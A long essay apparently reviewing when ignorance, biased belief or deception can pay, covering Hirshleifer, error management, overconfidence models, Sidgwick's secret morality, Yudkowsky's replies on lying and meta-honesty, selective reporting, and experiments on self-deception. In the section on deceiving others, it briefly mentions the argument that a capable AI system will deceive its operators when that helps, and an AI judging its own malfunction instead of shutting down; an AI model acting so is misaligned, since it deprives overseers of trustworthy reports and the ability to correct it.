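Now suppose the seller sees her open it. He will no longer accept 60, because he realises that she would pay it only for a full box. They can still agree on, say, 110 when the box is full. When it is empty they make no deal, because he cannot tell whether her low offer is honest. Each now gains 10 only half the time, or 5 on average. If she had looked in secret, she would have bought only full boxes at 60 and made 30 on average. So what she learned was valuable, and the harm came from the seller knowing that she had learned it.

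Sasaki, in *Ignorance as a Commitment Device*, finds that this kind of harm can arise under a broad class of conditions, not only in carefully chosen examples. When others can observe a player acquiring information, acquiring it can lower her payoff even if the information is free.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how ignorance can protect people from threats. A blackmailer gains nothing by sending a letter to a man he knows will never open it. The man's ignorance protects him only because the blackmailer knows about it. If the blackmailer expected the man to read the letter, he would send it, and might carry out the threat when no money arrived.

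Information can also be worthless or harmful to a whole community. In Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), everyone owns the same claims to next year's corn, 200 units each in a good year and 80 in a poor one. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell her claims to poor-year corn, which only she knows to be worthless, and end up with 333 units. But if everyone learns it at once, prices change immediately and everyone still ends up with 200. A public forecast is therefore worth nothing to them, although each would pay a good deal for a private one.

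A public forecast makes people worse off if it comes before they can agree to insure one another. Suppose that a wet year gives a hill farmer 100 sacks and a valley farmer none, a dry year does the reverse, and the two are equally likely. If the farmers agree beforehand to share, each is certain of 50 sacks. If a forecaster announces the weather first, the farmer who expects the good harvest will refuse to share, so before the announcement each faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing. If their satisfaction is the square root of what they get, that gamble is only as good as 25 certain sacks, and each would give up almost half her share to prevent the forecast. Hirshleifer reached the same general conclusion, that a community of cautious people would pay an outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded.

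He restricted this result to a world where people can only exchange what they have. If the farmers could plant different crops after hearing the forecast, the total harvest would rise, and they would have to weigh that gain against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a more recent economics paper, models both effects together and gives conditions under which public information does more harm than good, even when it is free and precise.

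### When finding out is expensive

The net value of information is its value minus its price, so the investor should buy her test only if it costs less than 28. Accuracy also takes time and effort, so a rational person will leave many of her beliefs rough.

*Epistemic vs. Instrumental Rationality*, a post on LessWrong, presents an extreme case as a simple conflict between the two kinds of rationality. Someone puts the chance that a meteorite will hit his flat tomorrow at about 10⁻¹⁸ and has to round it to either 0 or ½. For practical purposes 0 is much better, since at ½ he would have to move all his belongings out. But ½ is better on a logarithmic measure of accuracy, which gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens.

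Some readers of the post pointed out that the conflict depends on the choice of measure. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is about 10⁻¹⁸ for rounding to 0 and about 0.25 for rounding to ½, so the convenient answer is also the more accurate one.

### Error management: biased action or biased belief?

Another reader of the post asked when it would be worth buying a shield against the meteorite. Suppose the shield costs *S*, an unshielded strike causes a loss of *M*, and the probability of a strike is *p*. The shield is worth buying whenever *pM* is greater than *S*, so a very unlikely danger can be worth guarding against if it is bad enough.

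The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle used this kind of reasoning to explain human biases in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). Their theory, error management, holds that when one kind of mistake has usually done more harm than the other, natural selection favours creatures that lean towards the less harmful one, even if they make more mistakes overall. Similarly, people accept a smoke alarm that goes off when they make toast because a false alarm does less harm than a missed fire.

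Suppose a walker sees something in the grass that may be a snake. Jumping away from a stick is a loss of 1, and failing to jump away from a snake is a loss of 99. If the probability of a snake is *p*, her expected loss is 99*p* if she stays put and 1 − *p* if she jumps. She should jump whenever 99*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 1%, so she will usually be jumping away from a stick.

This is a good argument for jumping, but a walker doesn't need a false belief to do it. One walker, Anna, accurately estimates the probability of a snake and jumps if it is above 1%. Another, Beth, multiplies the true odds by 99 and jumps only if she then thinks a snake is more likely than not. When the true odds are 1 to 99, Beth believes they are even. They therefore jump on exactly the same occasions and do equally well, so we can't tell from seeing people jump at sticks whether their beliefs are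 accurate like Anna's or exaggerated like Beth's.

Beth does worse when she uses her belief for a different decision. Suppose the true chance of a snake is 5%, and the walkers can avoid the whole valley by a detour that costs 50. Anna estimates the chance correctly, so she calculates an expected cost of about 5 from the snake and stays on the path. Beth believes the chance is 84%, so she calculates an expected cost of about 83 and takes the detour. Her exaggeration was right for one ratio of costs, whereas Anna can use her accurate estimate with any ratio.

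A biased belief could still have evolved if selection could produce it more easily than an accurate belief with a separate threshold for each decision. The calculation gives no evidence for this claim about how brains evolved. It supports biased action, but doesn't favor either biased or accurate belief.

### Overconfidence in contests

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler made a stronger-sounding case for false beliefs in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011). In their model, two individuals want the same resource, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one does, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the resource. Each judges the other's strength imperfectly and claims the resource if she thinks she is stronger. An overconfident contestant overestimates her own strength by a fixed amount.

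In Johnson and Fowler's model, selection favours overconfidence when the resource is valuable enough relative to the losses from fighting and contestants are uncertain about each other's strength. Overconfident individuals take resources that stronger but more cautious rivals leave unclaimed, and don't walk away from fights they would have won. Unbiased beliefs are stable only under limited conditions. Overconfidence can benefit each contestant but harm the population, because when everyone is overconfident there are more fights over the same resources.

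If the resource is worth *r*, fighting harms a contestant by *c* and the rival is certain to fight, then a contestant with probability *p* of winning expects to gain *pr* − *c* from making a claim. She should therefore claim whenever *p* is above *c*/*r*. If the resource is worth 10 and the harm is 2, the threshold is 20%. But contestants in the model claim only when they think they are stronger, which is roughly a threshold of 50%. With accurate beliefs they would claim too rarely, and overconfidence corrects this.

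If fighting reduces a contestant's payoff by 7 instead, the threshold is 70% and the same rule makes accurate contestants too bold, so underconfidence would help them. A 30% chance that the rival will back down lowers the threshold from 70% to about 27%, and overconfidence is useful again.

A contestant who knew her real chances and compared them with the right threshold would do at least as well as an overconfident one. Johnson and Fowler's contestants cannot do this, because the model fixes their rule for making claims and lets only their confidence evolve. The result therefore depends on that restriction as well as on the value of the resource and the uncertainty. Overconfidence makes up for a poor decision rule here, much as bias does in error management.

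The reply fails when other people can tell what a person believes, because a false belief then affects them as well as the person's own decisions. The job applicant's confidence helped her because the interviewers could hear it. An accurate applicant with a lower threshold for applying would still have sounded hesitant.

### Who chooses the false belief?

These models describe cases where a false belief would be useful, but anyone who wants to use one has the same problem as Alexei, who needed an accurate estimate to tell whether deceiving himself would help. In the optimism example, overestimating the chances by 10 points was ideal and overestimating them by 30 was harmful, and a person would have to know the real chances to tell which she was doing.

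She might make the calculation once, before changing her mind. A commenter on the meteorite post described this procedure for approximations. A person predicts how he would act on the new belief, but uses his present beliefs to judge how well that would turn out. This could work for a short, isolated task, such as a race a runner has already decided to enter. It works badly for a belief she will keep for years, because circumstances may change and she will no longer have the accurate estimate she needs to recognize when to stop.

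Strategic ignorance avoids the difficulty. The smoker doesn't need to know how harmful cigarettes are to decide against finding out. She needs only the probabilities and a realistic view of her own willpower. The same is true of the dealer who leaves the box shut in front of the seller, and of the farmers who pay for silence. They can all misjudge whether ignorance will help, but they can use everything they know in deciding and need not believe anything false afterwards.

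In the models of optimism, error management and overconfidence, people don't choose their biases. In the error management and overconfidence models, natural selection adjusts the bias over generations, so nobody has to know the truth about a particular snake or rival. But selection favours whatever helped ancestors to survive and reproduce, which may not be what a person wants now. Brunnermeier and Parker attribute optimism to a hard-wired, unconscious process, and they assume that people don't know their beliefs may be biased. This explains how useful optimism could be widespread, but it doesn't give anyone a method for adopting it, and a person who learned about the process might start correcting for it.

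Such a process would still have to respond to real risks. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start with overly hopeful beliefs and think harder when they have more to lose, which would require only a rough sense of the stakes. This safeguard is weaker when wishful thinking also distorts that sense of the stakes. Clifford's shipowner, for example, was responsible for a shipload of emigrants but persuaded himself that Providence would look after them.

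## The argument that deceiving others pays, and the replies

Someone who deceives others still knows the truth, so she can judge whether a lie will help and change course if it stops working. Anyone who judges actions only by their results may therefore find deceiving others more promising than self-deception.

### The argument and Sidgwick's secret morality

The argument runs as follows.

1. People act on their beliefs, so what happens depends partly on what they believe.
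2. In some cases, people would bring about a better outcome if they held a certain false belief.
3. Someone else can sometimes cause that belief without doing enough harm along the way to cancel the benefit.
4. An agent who cares only about outcomes will choose whichever action has the best expected outcome.
5. Such an agent will therefore sometimes deceive people.

"Better" means better by the agent's own goals, which may be generous. Most people accept the conclusion in extreme cases, such as lying to the Gestapo to protect Jews hidden in one's house. But the same reasoning could justify a charity in exaggerating its results to raise money. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky complains of people who urged him to lie about the Singularity, the arrival of AI that surpasses human intelligence, to win more support. Rationalists also apply the argument to AI systems, saying that one that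 is good at finding ways to reach its goals will tend to find deception whenever deceiving its operators would help.

The argument concludes only that such an agent will *sometimes* deceive, so showing that most lies fail does not refute it. One can reject the fourth premise, for instance by holding that people have a right to the truth. *Deontology for Consequentialists* distinguishes this from refusing to lie because one can never be sure enough that lying will help, which is still a calculation of consequences. Yudkowsky's own replies are mostly about consequences too. They concern the third premise and whether anyone can tell when it holds.

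The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an older form of the argument in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he thought the right action was the one that produced the most happiness overall. He pointed out that a community may need most people to follow a rule and still benefit when a few break it. An army marching over a bridge might bring it down, but one traveller won't, and a sensible doctor who prescribes a diet also recommends an occasional lapse.

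Some lies are harmless only while few other people are lying. If everyone learns this, many people will assume that their own lies are harmless, and together those lies will do damage. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. In a passage that *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006) reproduces, he added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret, and that the doctrine that secret morality is useful "should itself be kept esoteric".

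A utilitarian who follows this advice deceives people about her principles as well as the facts. Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick. They think that anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to accept that secrecy sometimes affects whether an action is right, and that accepting this helps to explain how people can disapprove of some implications of such a theory and still have reason to hold it. This may show that the view is consistent, but not that anyone can reliably pick out the right exceptions. Sidgwick thought it usually best for people to believe that secrecy never excuses a wrong action. The public can't discourage bad behaviour it doesn't know about, and people who conceal things get out of the habit of telling the truth.

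### Losing people's trust

An obvious reply is that liars lose other people's trust. Suppose a lie brings a one-time gain of 10. While others trust the liar, she gains 2 in every later round of dealings with them, and she values each round at 0.9 times the one before because it is further away. Future trust is then worth

2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9³ + … = 18.

If others detect the lie with probability *d* and then never trust her again, her expected loss is 18*d*. The lie is a mistake only if that loss is greater than 10, which requires *d* to be above about 56%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

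| Gain from the lie | Discount factor | Value of future trust | Lie loses if the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 38 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 18 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | Never loses |
| 20 | 0.9 | 18 | Never loses |

The reply therefore works well for colleagues who expect to deal with one another for decades, and badly for strangers who meet once. It also fails when the liar thinks the gain is enormous. Someone who believes that one lie could prevent human extinction will not be deterred by the risk of losing people's trust.

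These figures, however, count only the trust that the liar loses. Suppose that when the public catches one campaign group lying, it also stops trusting nine similar groups. If the group cares about their common cause, it should count a loss of 180, and the threshold falls from 56% to about 6%. A selfish group would ignore the other nine, but the argument for deception often comes from people who say they are acting for a cause, and they can't consistently leave out the harm to their allies.

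### Lies that need more lies

A lie may also be harder to hide than the liar expects. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a man who hides where he has been by claiming he was on a business trip. When someone asks what the trip was about, he invents secret negotiations with a major client. The questioner is pleased and wants to phone the man's boss to say thank you, so the man has to say that the boss is out of the office. Because facts are connected, liars often fail to foresee which other facts they will have to misrepresent.

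This strengthens the reply about trust. A 10% chance that a single lie exposes the liar is well below the 56% threshold. But if he has to tell eight such lies, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one exposes him is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

A lie can also come out long after it is told. Yudkowsky mentions rapists and false accusers whom new forms of evidence exposed years later. Suppose the lie has the same chance of coming out in each later round. A chance of only one in nine, or about 11%, lowers the value of future trust from 18 to 8, which cancels the gain of 10.

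Yudkowsky concedes that many lies are never found out, and one of his own examples turned out to be such a lie. He had supposed that a geologist might catch someone who picked up a pebble from a driveway and claimed to have found it on a beach. In *Dark Side Epistemology* he reports that a geologist told him most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so the lie would have worked. People can overestimate the risk of a lie as well as underestimate it, and those who know little about geology can't tell which mistake they are making.

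He concludes that honesty or silence carries less unforeseen risk than an outright lie. But silence can mislead too, and the man selling a car with a failing gearbox had no lie to protect because he never told one. Some people try to lighten the burden of lying by coming to believe the lie, which psychologists have studied in experiments on persuasion.

### Lies that only seem justified

Yudkowsky puts more weight on the unreliability of human judgment. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they were seizing power for the good of the tribe, when the power mostly benefited themselves. If so, the feeling that one ought to cheat for the common good is poor evidence that cheating would serve it. He therefore recommends rules that sound contradictory, such as that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to gain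 power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He still reasons from consequences, but he uses them to judge the rule rather than each decision.

The reasoning is like that of the medical test for a rare virus. Suppose a woman considers lying for a good cause on a thousand occasions, and the lie would do more good than harm on fifty of them. She approves of 45 of those fifty lies, but also of 190 of the 950 harmful ones, because they suit her. Only 19% of the 235 lies she approves of are justified. If each good lie gains 10 and each harmful one loses 10, she will lose 1,450 overall by following her judgment. She would lose nothing by never lying, although she would give up some good lies.

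If half the lies would do good and she judged them with the same skill, she would approve of 450 good ones and 100 harmful ones, for a gain of 3,500. The case for a rule against lying therefore depends on the kind of lie it covers. Nearly every lie that protects a fugitive from the Gestapo does good, so an exception for such lies is safe even if people's judgment is mediocre. Lies that raise money for the liar's own organisation are much more suspect.

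The direction of the bias also matters. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who exaggerate the harm their self-interested actions do to others. They would be afraid to breathe because they might use up someone else's oxygen, and they would need a rule to help themselves more often. He offers little evidence for his evolutionary story, but his reply depends only on the weaker claim that people tend to misjudge actions that benefit them.

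Yudkowsky discusses a hard case in *Ethical Injunctions*, the sabotage of a Norwegian ferry during the Second World War. Knut Haukelid and three others boarded the ferry to destroy a shipment of heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research. When the watchman found them, Haukelid said they were hiding from the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid thought of warning him, decided that it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to criticise Haukelid, but thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway. The deception may have been right given what the saboteurs knew, even if it achieved much less than they hoped.

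Someone who accepts all this might propose to correct for her bias by demanding much stronger evidence before lying. Yudkowsky replies that the same bias can affect the correction. He compares her to a malfunctioning AI system deciding whether its own malfunction is serious, when its designers would prefer it to shut down automatically. He also advises people to ask, before they are tempted, whether they are wiser than their ethics.

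This is a good reason to settle on a rule beforehand, but it leaves open which rule to choose. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether he can endorse an ethical rule with no exceptions, though he is more confident about a rule against self-deception.

The historical evidence is also less clear than it seems, because people hear about failed deceptions much more often than successful ones. A list of notorious frauds will therefore exaggerate how often lying goes wrong. One notorious case is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruists' largest donors. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruists cited *Ends Don't Justify Means* in posts condemning fraud for good causes, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried.

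### Being honest about when one would lie

In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky tried to state a rule that permits a few lies without giving people an excuse for more. He had grown up with the rule never to say anything literally false. But he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, so he couldn't truthfully promise always to keep it.

Refusing to answer solves only some of these problems. A navy can keep secret which submarines carry nuclear weapons by always declining to say. But when a man's friend casually asks what he did last night, the friend expects an answer. If the man refuses only after hiding a fugitive, his refusal gives him away, and if he refuses every time in case he someday hides one, he can hardly have a conversation.

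Yudkowsky proposes that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and should answer truthfully when asked in what sort of situation they would lie. Before telling a lie, they should ask themselves whether they would publicly defend lying in such a case. He insists that this is "not an escape hatch" that lets people tell whatever lies they like as long as they admit to it when asked.

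In an example that is uncomfortable for him, he imagines having a temporary psychotic breakdown, robbing a bank, and being able to keep the news from getting out. He says he would try to avoid literal falsehoods but might conceal the robbery to avoid ruining his work, though he would tell people who were relying on his stability. Readers may think less of him for this, but his admission helps them judge when to believe him.

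The rule excludes Sidgwick's secret morality. A fundraiser who would exaggerate her charity's results to help its beneficiaries has to say so if donors ask about her policy, and they will then discount her figures. The householder, by contrast, can tell all her friends that she would lie to protect a fugitive, and they will trust her no less. So the rule tends to allow lies that people can defend to those whose trust they need. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, supports the rule on similar grounds, because people who don't understand where others draw the line will find it hard to cooperate with them.

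But Yudkowsky's rule works only if people ask about someone's policy on lying and get a sincere answer. Someone already willing to lie to donors for a good cause may also be willing to lie about her policy, and the donors can't easily check. Yudkowsky also worries that people take a rule seriously only when it claims to have no exceptions, and that they will remember his as permission to lie if nobody asks exactly the right question.

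Zack Davis, a rationalist blogger, objected that the proposal addresses the wrong problem. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), Davis argues that people seldom need to tell an outright lie, because they can mislead others with true statements. Someone who wants to deceive others but has promised only not to lie may just get practice at other methods.

Davis's example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute wants to discredit a new alloy that has passed every test. The institute announces that a crack "may" appear after heavy use and that nobody can entirely rule out an unknown reaction. A scientist could check each sentence, find it literally true, and sign a report that leaves the public believing the opposite of what the tests found. Davis admits to having no better theory of honesty.

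### Misleading people with true reports

Davis had already shown, in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), how far carefully chosen truths can mislead people. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time, and a listener thinks the two equally likely. A reporter flips it ten times and gets five heads and five tails. She truthfully describes the five heads and doesn't mention the tails.

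Each head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one. A listener who assumes that he has heard about a typical selection of flips multiplies 1.5 by itself five times and gets odds of 7.6 to 1 that the coin is biased, a probability of 88%. But each tail is only 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as likely with the biased coin. The full record therefore gives odds of

1.5⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.24,

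or about 4 to 1 against the biased coin, a probability of 19%. The listener has reached the wrong conclusion from five true statements.

He could correct for this if he knew that the reporter mentions only heads and that she flipped the coin ten times. He would then work out that the other five flips were tails and get the right answer. Knowing only that she is selective wouldn't be enough, because his answer depends on how many tails he thinks she left out. If he assumed one, the odds would still be almost 4 to 1 in favour of the biased coin, and if he assumed three, the evidence would be roughly balanced.

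Selective reporting has similar effects in science. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, describes how researchers and journals favour positive results, so published estimates are often at least twice the true effect size. Policymakers act on these estimates and are then disappointed. This can happen even if no researcher states anything false.

Most of the replies to the argument for lying are weak against misleading people with true statements. The reporter's five statements are all correct, so she risks less damage to her reputation if someone checks them, and she doesn't need lies to protect them. Meta-honesty as Yudkowsky defines it would require her to describe her policy to anyone who asks, but many listeners won't think to ask how she chose her examples. Only the reply about unreliable judgment applies equally, because she can be as wrong about the benefits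 of misleading people with true statements as she can about the benefits of lying.

Davis is particularly concerned about groups whose members all leave out the same things. In an imaginary city that the Green party controls, facts that seem to favour the Greens, facts that seem to favour the rival Blues, and neutral facts are equally common. Anyone who mentions fewer than three green facts for each blue one risks losing friends and promotions. Suppose that nine facts bear on a decision, three of each kind. Green partisans report no blue facts. Honest but cautious people each mention one blue fact and choose different ones, so all three reach the public, but each only a third as often as the other facts.

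Davis scores the resulting debates by the entropy of the facts that people hear, which rises as attention spreads more evenly over more facts. Full and equal reporting scores 3.17, the cautious group 3.03 and the partisans 2.58. By this measure, the cautious group appears to do little damage, but Davis warns that the assumptions are invented. The measure also doesn't capture which side the omissions favor. A balanced debate that covers two facts of each kind scores 2.58, the same as the partisans' unbalanced one. For a listener who wants to know which party is right, a small but consistent tilt may matter more than the number of facts.

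Davis suggests that people who feel they have to leave things out should say so, at least to those they trust. One reader did so, announcing that he generally avoids national politics online. But he noted that topics become controversial without warning, and that someone who then announces he won't discuss one may draw the attention he wanted to avoid.

### Objecting to a true statement because of its effects

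People who think a truth will do harm sometimes ask others not to state it. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, examined this in *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019). In it, two characters, Carter and Quinn, discuss an imaginary charity called People Against Drowning Puppies, which spent $1.2 million in a year and claims to have saved 2,170 puppies, or one for every $553. Carter has talked to former employees and calculates that it saved only 138, or one for about $8,700. Quinn replies that it is bad to say this whether or not it is true, because donations will fall and more puppies will drown.

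Carter answers that a statement isn't false just because it has bad effects. Quinn agrees, but sees no reason to say true things that do harm. Carter then notices that Quinn's objection is circular. Protecting the charity's income is worthwhile only if the charity is good, and Carter's figure is evidence about whether it is, so Quinn is using a belief that the charity is good to keep out evidence that it isn't. If other people are as willing to lie for their causes as Quinn is, then much of what Quinn believes about charities also comes from people willing to lie.

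They eventually agree on a compromise. A community may consider consequences when it makes general rules, such as a ban on discussing people's sex lives without their consent. An individual may also consider them privately and decide to keep quiet. But nobody should object to a relevant factual claim on the grounds that making it is harmful.

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist, replied in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019) that Taylor had chosen too easy an example, because Carter's statement does good overall. It encourages donors to check results and may lead them to better charities. Kaufman proposes a harder case, in which Carter runs a small study of a new infant vaccine and finds more autism in the group that received it. The finding may well be a fluke, but newspapers could use it to frighten parents away from other vaccines, and children could die of measles as a result. Kaufman thinks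 Carter should tell other researchers and the regulator, who can investigate, but not the popular press.

Taylor accepted that Carter need not tell everyone. But she pointed out that the study is also some evidence about whether vaccines are safe, so Carter should weigh it before deciding how harmful publicising it would be. Otherwise Carter would make Quinn's mistake. Kaufman's advice avoids the worst of that mistake, because it gives the evidence to the people best able to show that the established view is wrong.

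Another case in the comments on *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* concerns a critic who is only 55% sure that a charity is dishonest. If her public accusation would do good *G* if right and harm *H* if wrong, she should make it only if 0.55*G* exceeds 0.45*H*, so *H* must be less than about 1.2 times *G*. At 90% confidence, the harm could be up to nine times the good. The commenter suggests that she could first ask the charity to explain its figures, or ask in public whether anyone can make sense of them. Either would probably bring out more of the truth than an accusation or silence.

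Taylor's compromise still lets individuals decide what to leave out. One commenter, for example, thought that if advanced AI is coming, stopping global warming is worth much less than people suppose. But many listeners care about the climate and would respond to this by doubting that advanced AI is coming. The commenter cared more about their having accurate beliefs about AI, and so was willing never to mention the claim about global warming.

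Another participant replied that a Coca-Cola salesman could use the same method to convince people that they should drink Coke, by never mentioning any truth that might put them off. This participant distinguished informing people, which means giving them what they need to think for themselves, from persuading them, which means trying to control what they conclude. The commenter might answer that, unlike the salesman, he is trying to make people's most important beliefs more accurate. But he can do that only if he is right about AI, and people who know the counterarguments are less likely to correct him if they use the same method.

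Several commenters hoped to solve the problem by being careful in public and candid in private. That protects a group's thinking only if its members have a source of information other than one another's public statements. They mostly use private conversations to discuss things they have read or heard in public, so if everyone simplifies for the public, they will end up reasoning from one another's simplifications.

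## Experiments on self-deception, confidence and persuasion

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) develop this idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that self-deception removes the signs that give liars away and the mental effort of lying, and that self-deceivers face less punishment if the falsehood is discovered. It also lets people show more confidence than is justified.

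*Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), a commentary on their article, objects that research contradicts their claim that people are good at detecting lies. If liars rarely get caught, they have less to gain from believing what they say. The commentary adds that people who believe their own stories aren't lying. But their listeners can still end up with a false belief, so the hypothesis matters whether or not the speaker counts as lying.

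The hypothesis is right only if the prospect of persuading others distorts what people believe and the distorted belief makes them more persuasive. To test the first part, researchers can choose at random which participants expect to persuade others, ask everyone privately what they believe, and pay for accurate answers so that nobody gains by bluffing. The second part is harder to test because confident people may also be more outgoing or better looking, which could itself make them persuasive. Researchers therefore need to change people's confidence at random and see whether others find them more convincing.

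### An intelligence test followed by an interview

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested both parts in a Munich laboratory. They gave 288 people a ten-minute intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short interviews that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the interviews yet. Everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in their group's top two, and answering honestly gave them a better chance of winning a €3 prize.

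People who expected to have to persuade someone in an interview put their chance of being in the top two of their group of four at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for those who didn't. Half of each group is in its top two, so the average should have been 50%. People were therefore overconfident in both cases, and expecting the interview added about four points. For someone whose real chance was 50%, moving from 57.8% to 62.0% would worsen the expected Brier score only from 0.256 to 0.264.

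This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when one person in the uninformed group, who had put their chances at 5%, was excluded. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. Combining both samples gives a difference of about six points, with a plausible range of three to nine.

For the second part of the test, the researchers changed the contestants' confidence with feedback that was sometimes misleading. Each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls if the contestant was in the top two and 5 if not. A black ball was therefore evidence of being in the top two, but it was wrong often enough that equally able contestants formed different beliefs. Each contestant then sat opposite four employers in turn and said a single sentence, giving the probability that he or she was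 in the top two. The employers, who earned more for accurate judgments, had a few seconds to study the speaker's face and posture.

Contestants who drew a black ball got ratings 5.7 points higher than equally successful contestants who drew a red one. The researchers estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's rating by about 0.32 points. The four to six points of confidence that self-deception added in the first result would therefore raise a rating by only one to two points out of 100. That gain would not make up for the lost opportunities if the confidence also stopped a job applicant from applying elsewhere.

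The black ball also differs from self-deception because it was real evidence, and contestants were right to become more confident when they saw it, even if it happened to mislead them. The experiment shows that confidence persuades, but doesn't compare people who have deceived themselves with people who know the truth and exaggerate. Exaggeration seems to have worked too. Among contestants with similar private beliefs, those who announced a figure ten points higher got ratings nearly three points higher, although the researchers didn't assign the announcements at random. Private confidence still affected ratings after the researchers allowed for the announced figure, so employers were apparently also responding to how people looked or sounded.

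If self-deception works by hiding the signs of lying, it should help most against listeners who can spot them. In a third of the sessions, employers first read a three-minute guide to signs such as fidgeting and fast breathing. Private confidence had no detectable benefit in these sessions, and its estimated effect was slightly negative. But by chance very few of the contestants in them drew a misleading ball, so the researchers could hardly separate the effect of confidence from that of ability and drew no conclusion.

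A 2026 experiment on bodily signs of deception, *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, also gave people uncertain feedback about their performance. When they made their claims, their skin conductance and behaviour still changed in ways similar to deception. The researchers speculate that these people may have partly deceived themselves. If so, self-deception didn't remove the signs of deception, as it is supposed to.

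### Choosing which evidence to see

People can also distort their beliefs by stopping their research at a convenient point. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) offered people a bonus for writing persuasively about a stranger. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 people online watched short videos of a man called Mark and could stop at any break. Some had to present him as likeable, some had to present him as unlikeable, and others could convey whatever impression they formed. Some viewers saw good behaviour first, such as Mark returning a lost wallet, and later saw him punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

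Participants who had to make Mark seem likeable stopped watching sooner if the favourable videos came first. They came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. The reverse happened among those who had to make him seem unlikeable. Participants misled themselves by failing to allow for the videos they hadn't seen, much as someone who reports only the heads from a series of coin tosses misleads her listeners.

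The evidence for the last step, from belief to persuasion, is weaker because the researchers assigned the writers' goals but not their beliefs. A writer who watched mostly favorable videos of Mark also had more favorable material, which could make her essay convincing whatever she believed about him. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare writers who had the same material but different beliefs.

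Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, applied a similar idea to people's beliefs about themselves. They gave 600 people an online general-knowledge test. Half first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their scores for money. The other half made their estimates before they knew about the essay. The group that wrote first gave estimates 0.65 points higher on a scale of 0 to 31, although the two groups had done equally well. They also thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants, compared with 70% in the other group, when the true average must be about 50%.

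The shift in estimated rank made an existing error larger, but the shift in estimated scores may have brought participants closer to the truth, because on average they slightly underestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Whether the prospect of persuading others makes people less accurate depends partly on whether they already overestimate or underestimate themselves.

Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Those about to write the essay had answered 80% of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their scores. In the online study, this gap arose mainly because people who wanted to be accurate checked the questions they were least sure of. When the researchers repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, however, the essay writers picked questions that made them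 look better than they were.

Soldà and colleagues also predicted that people would become more overconfident when they could choose their own feedback, but found no clear evidence of this. The evidence that confidence persuaded the reviewers was mixed. Online reviewers guessed scores about half a point higher for people who wrote the essay first, but the difference was no longer clear after subtracting the writers' actual scores. In the laboratory, the reviewers' guesses did not differ clearly. The working paper still reported that confidence had a positive effect on persuasiveness, while the published version reported only "suggestive evidence" of this effect.

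### Debaters who come to believe their own side

These participants had little experience of persuading people and little reason to care about the task. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied people who had both, surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021. The organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, and gave it 15 minutes to prepare. Everyone knew that the assignment was random, so they could not infer from it which side was right.

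Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that a factual claim helpful to one side was true. For the motion on free movement, one claim was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. The debaters also estimated the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the other debates on the same motion, a result that did not depend on their own skill. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

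Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for a motion rated facts that helped it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did, and they were 5.9 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. Their donations hardly differed. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed them again after an hour of debate, in which everyone heard the other side's arguments. The gap in factual beliefs was then 5.1 points, but none of the three measures had changed by a statistically clear amount. About 80% of the 5.1-point gap remained the next day.

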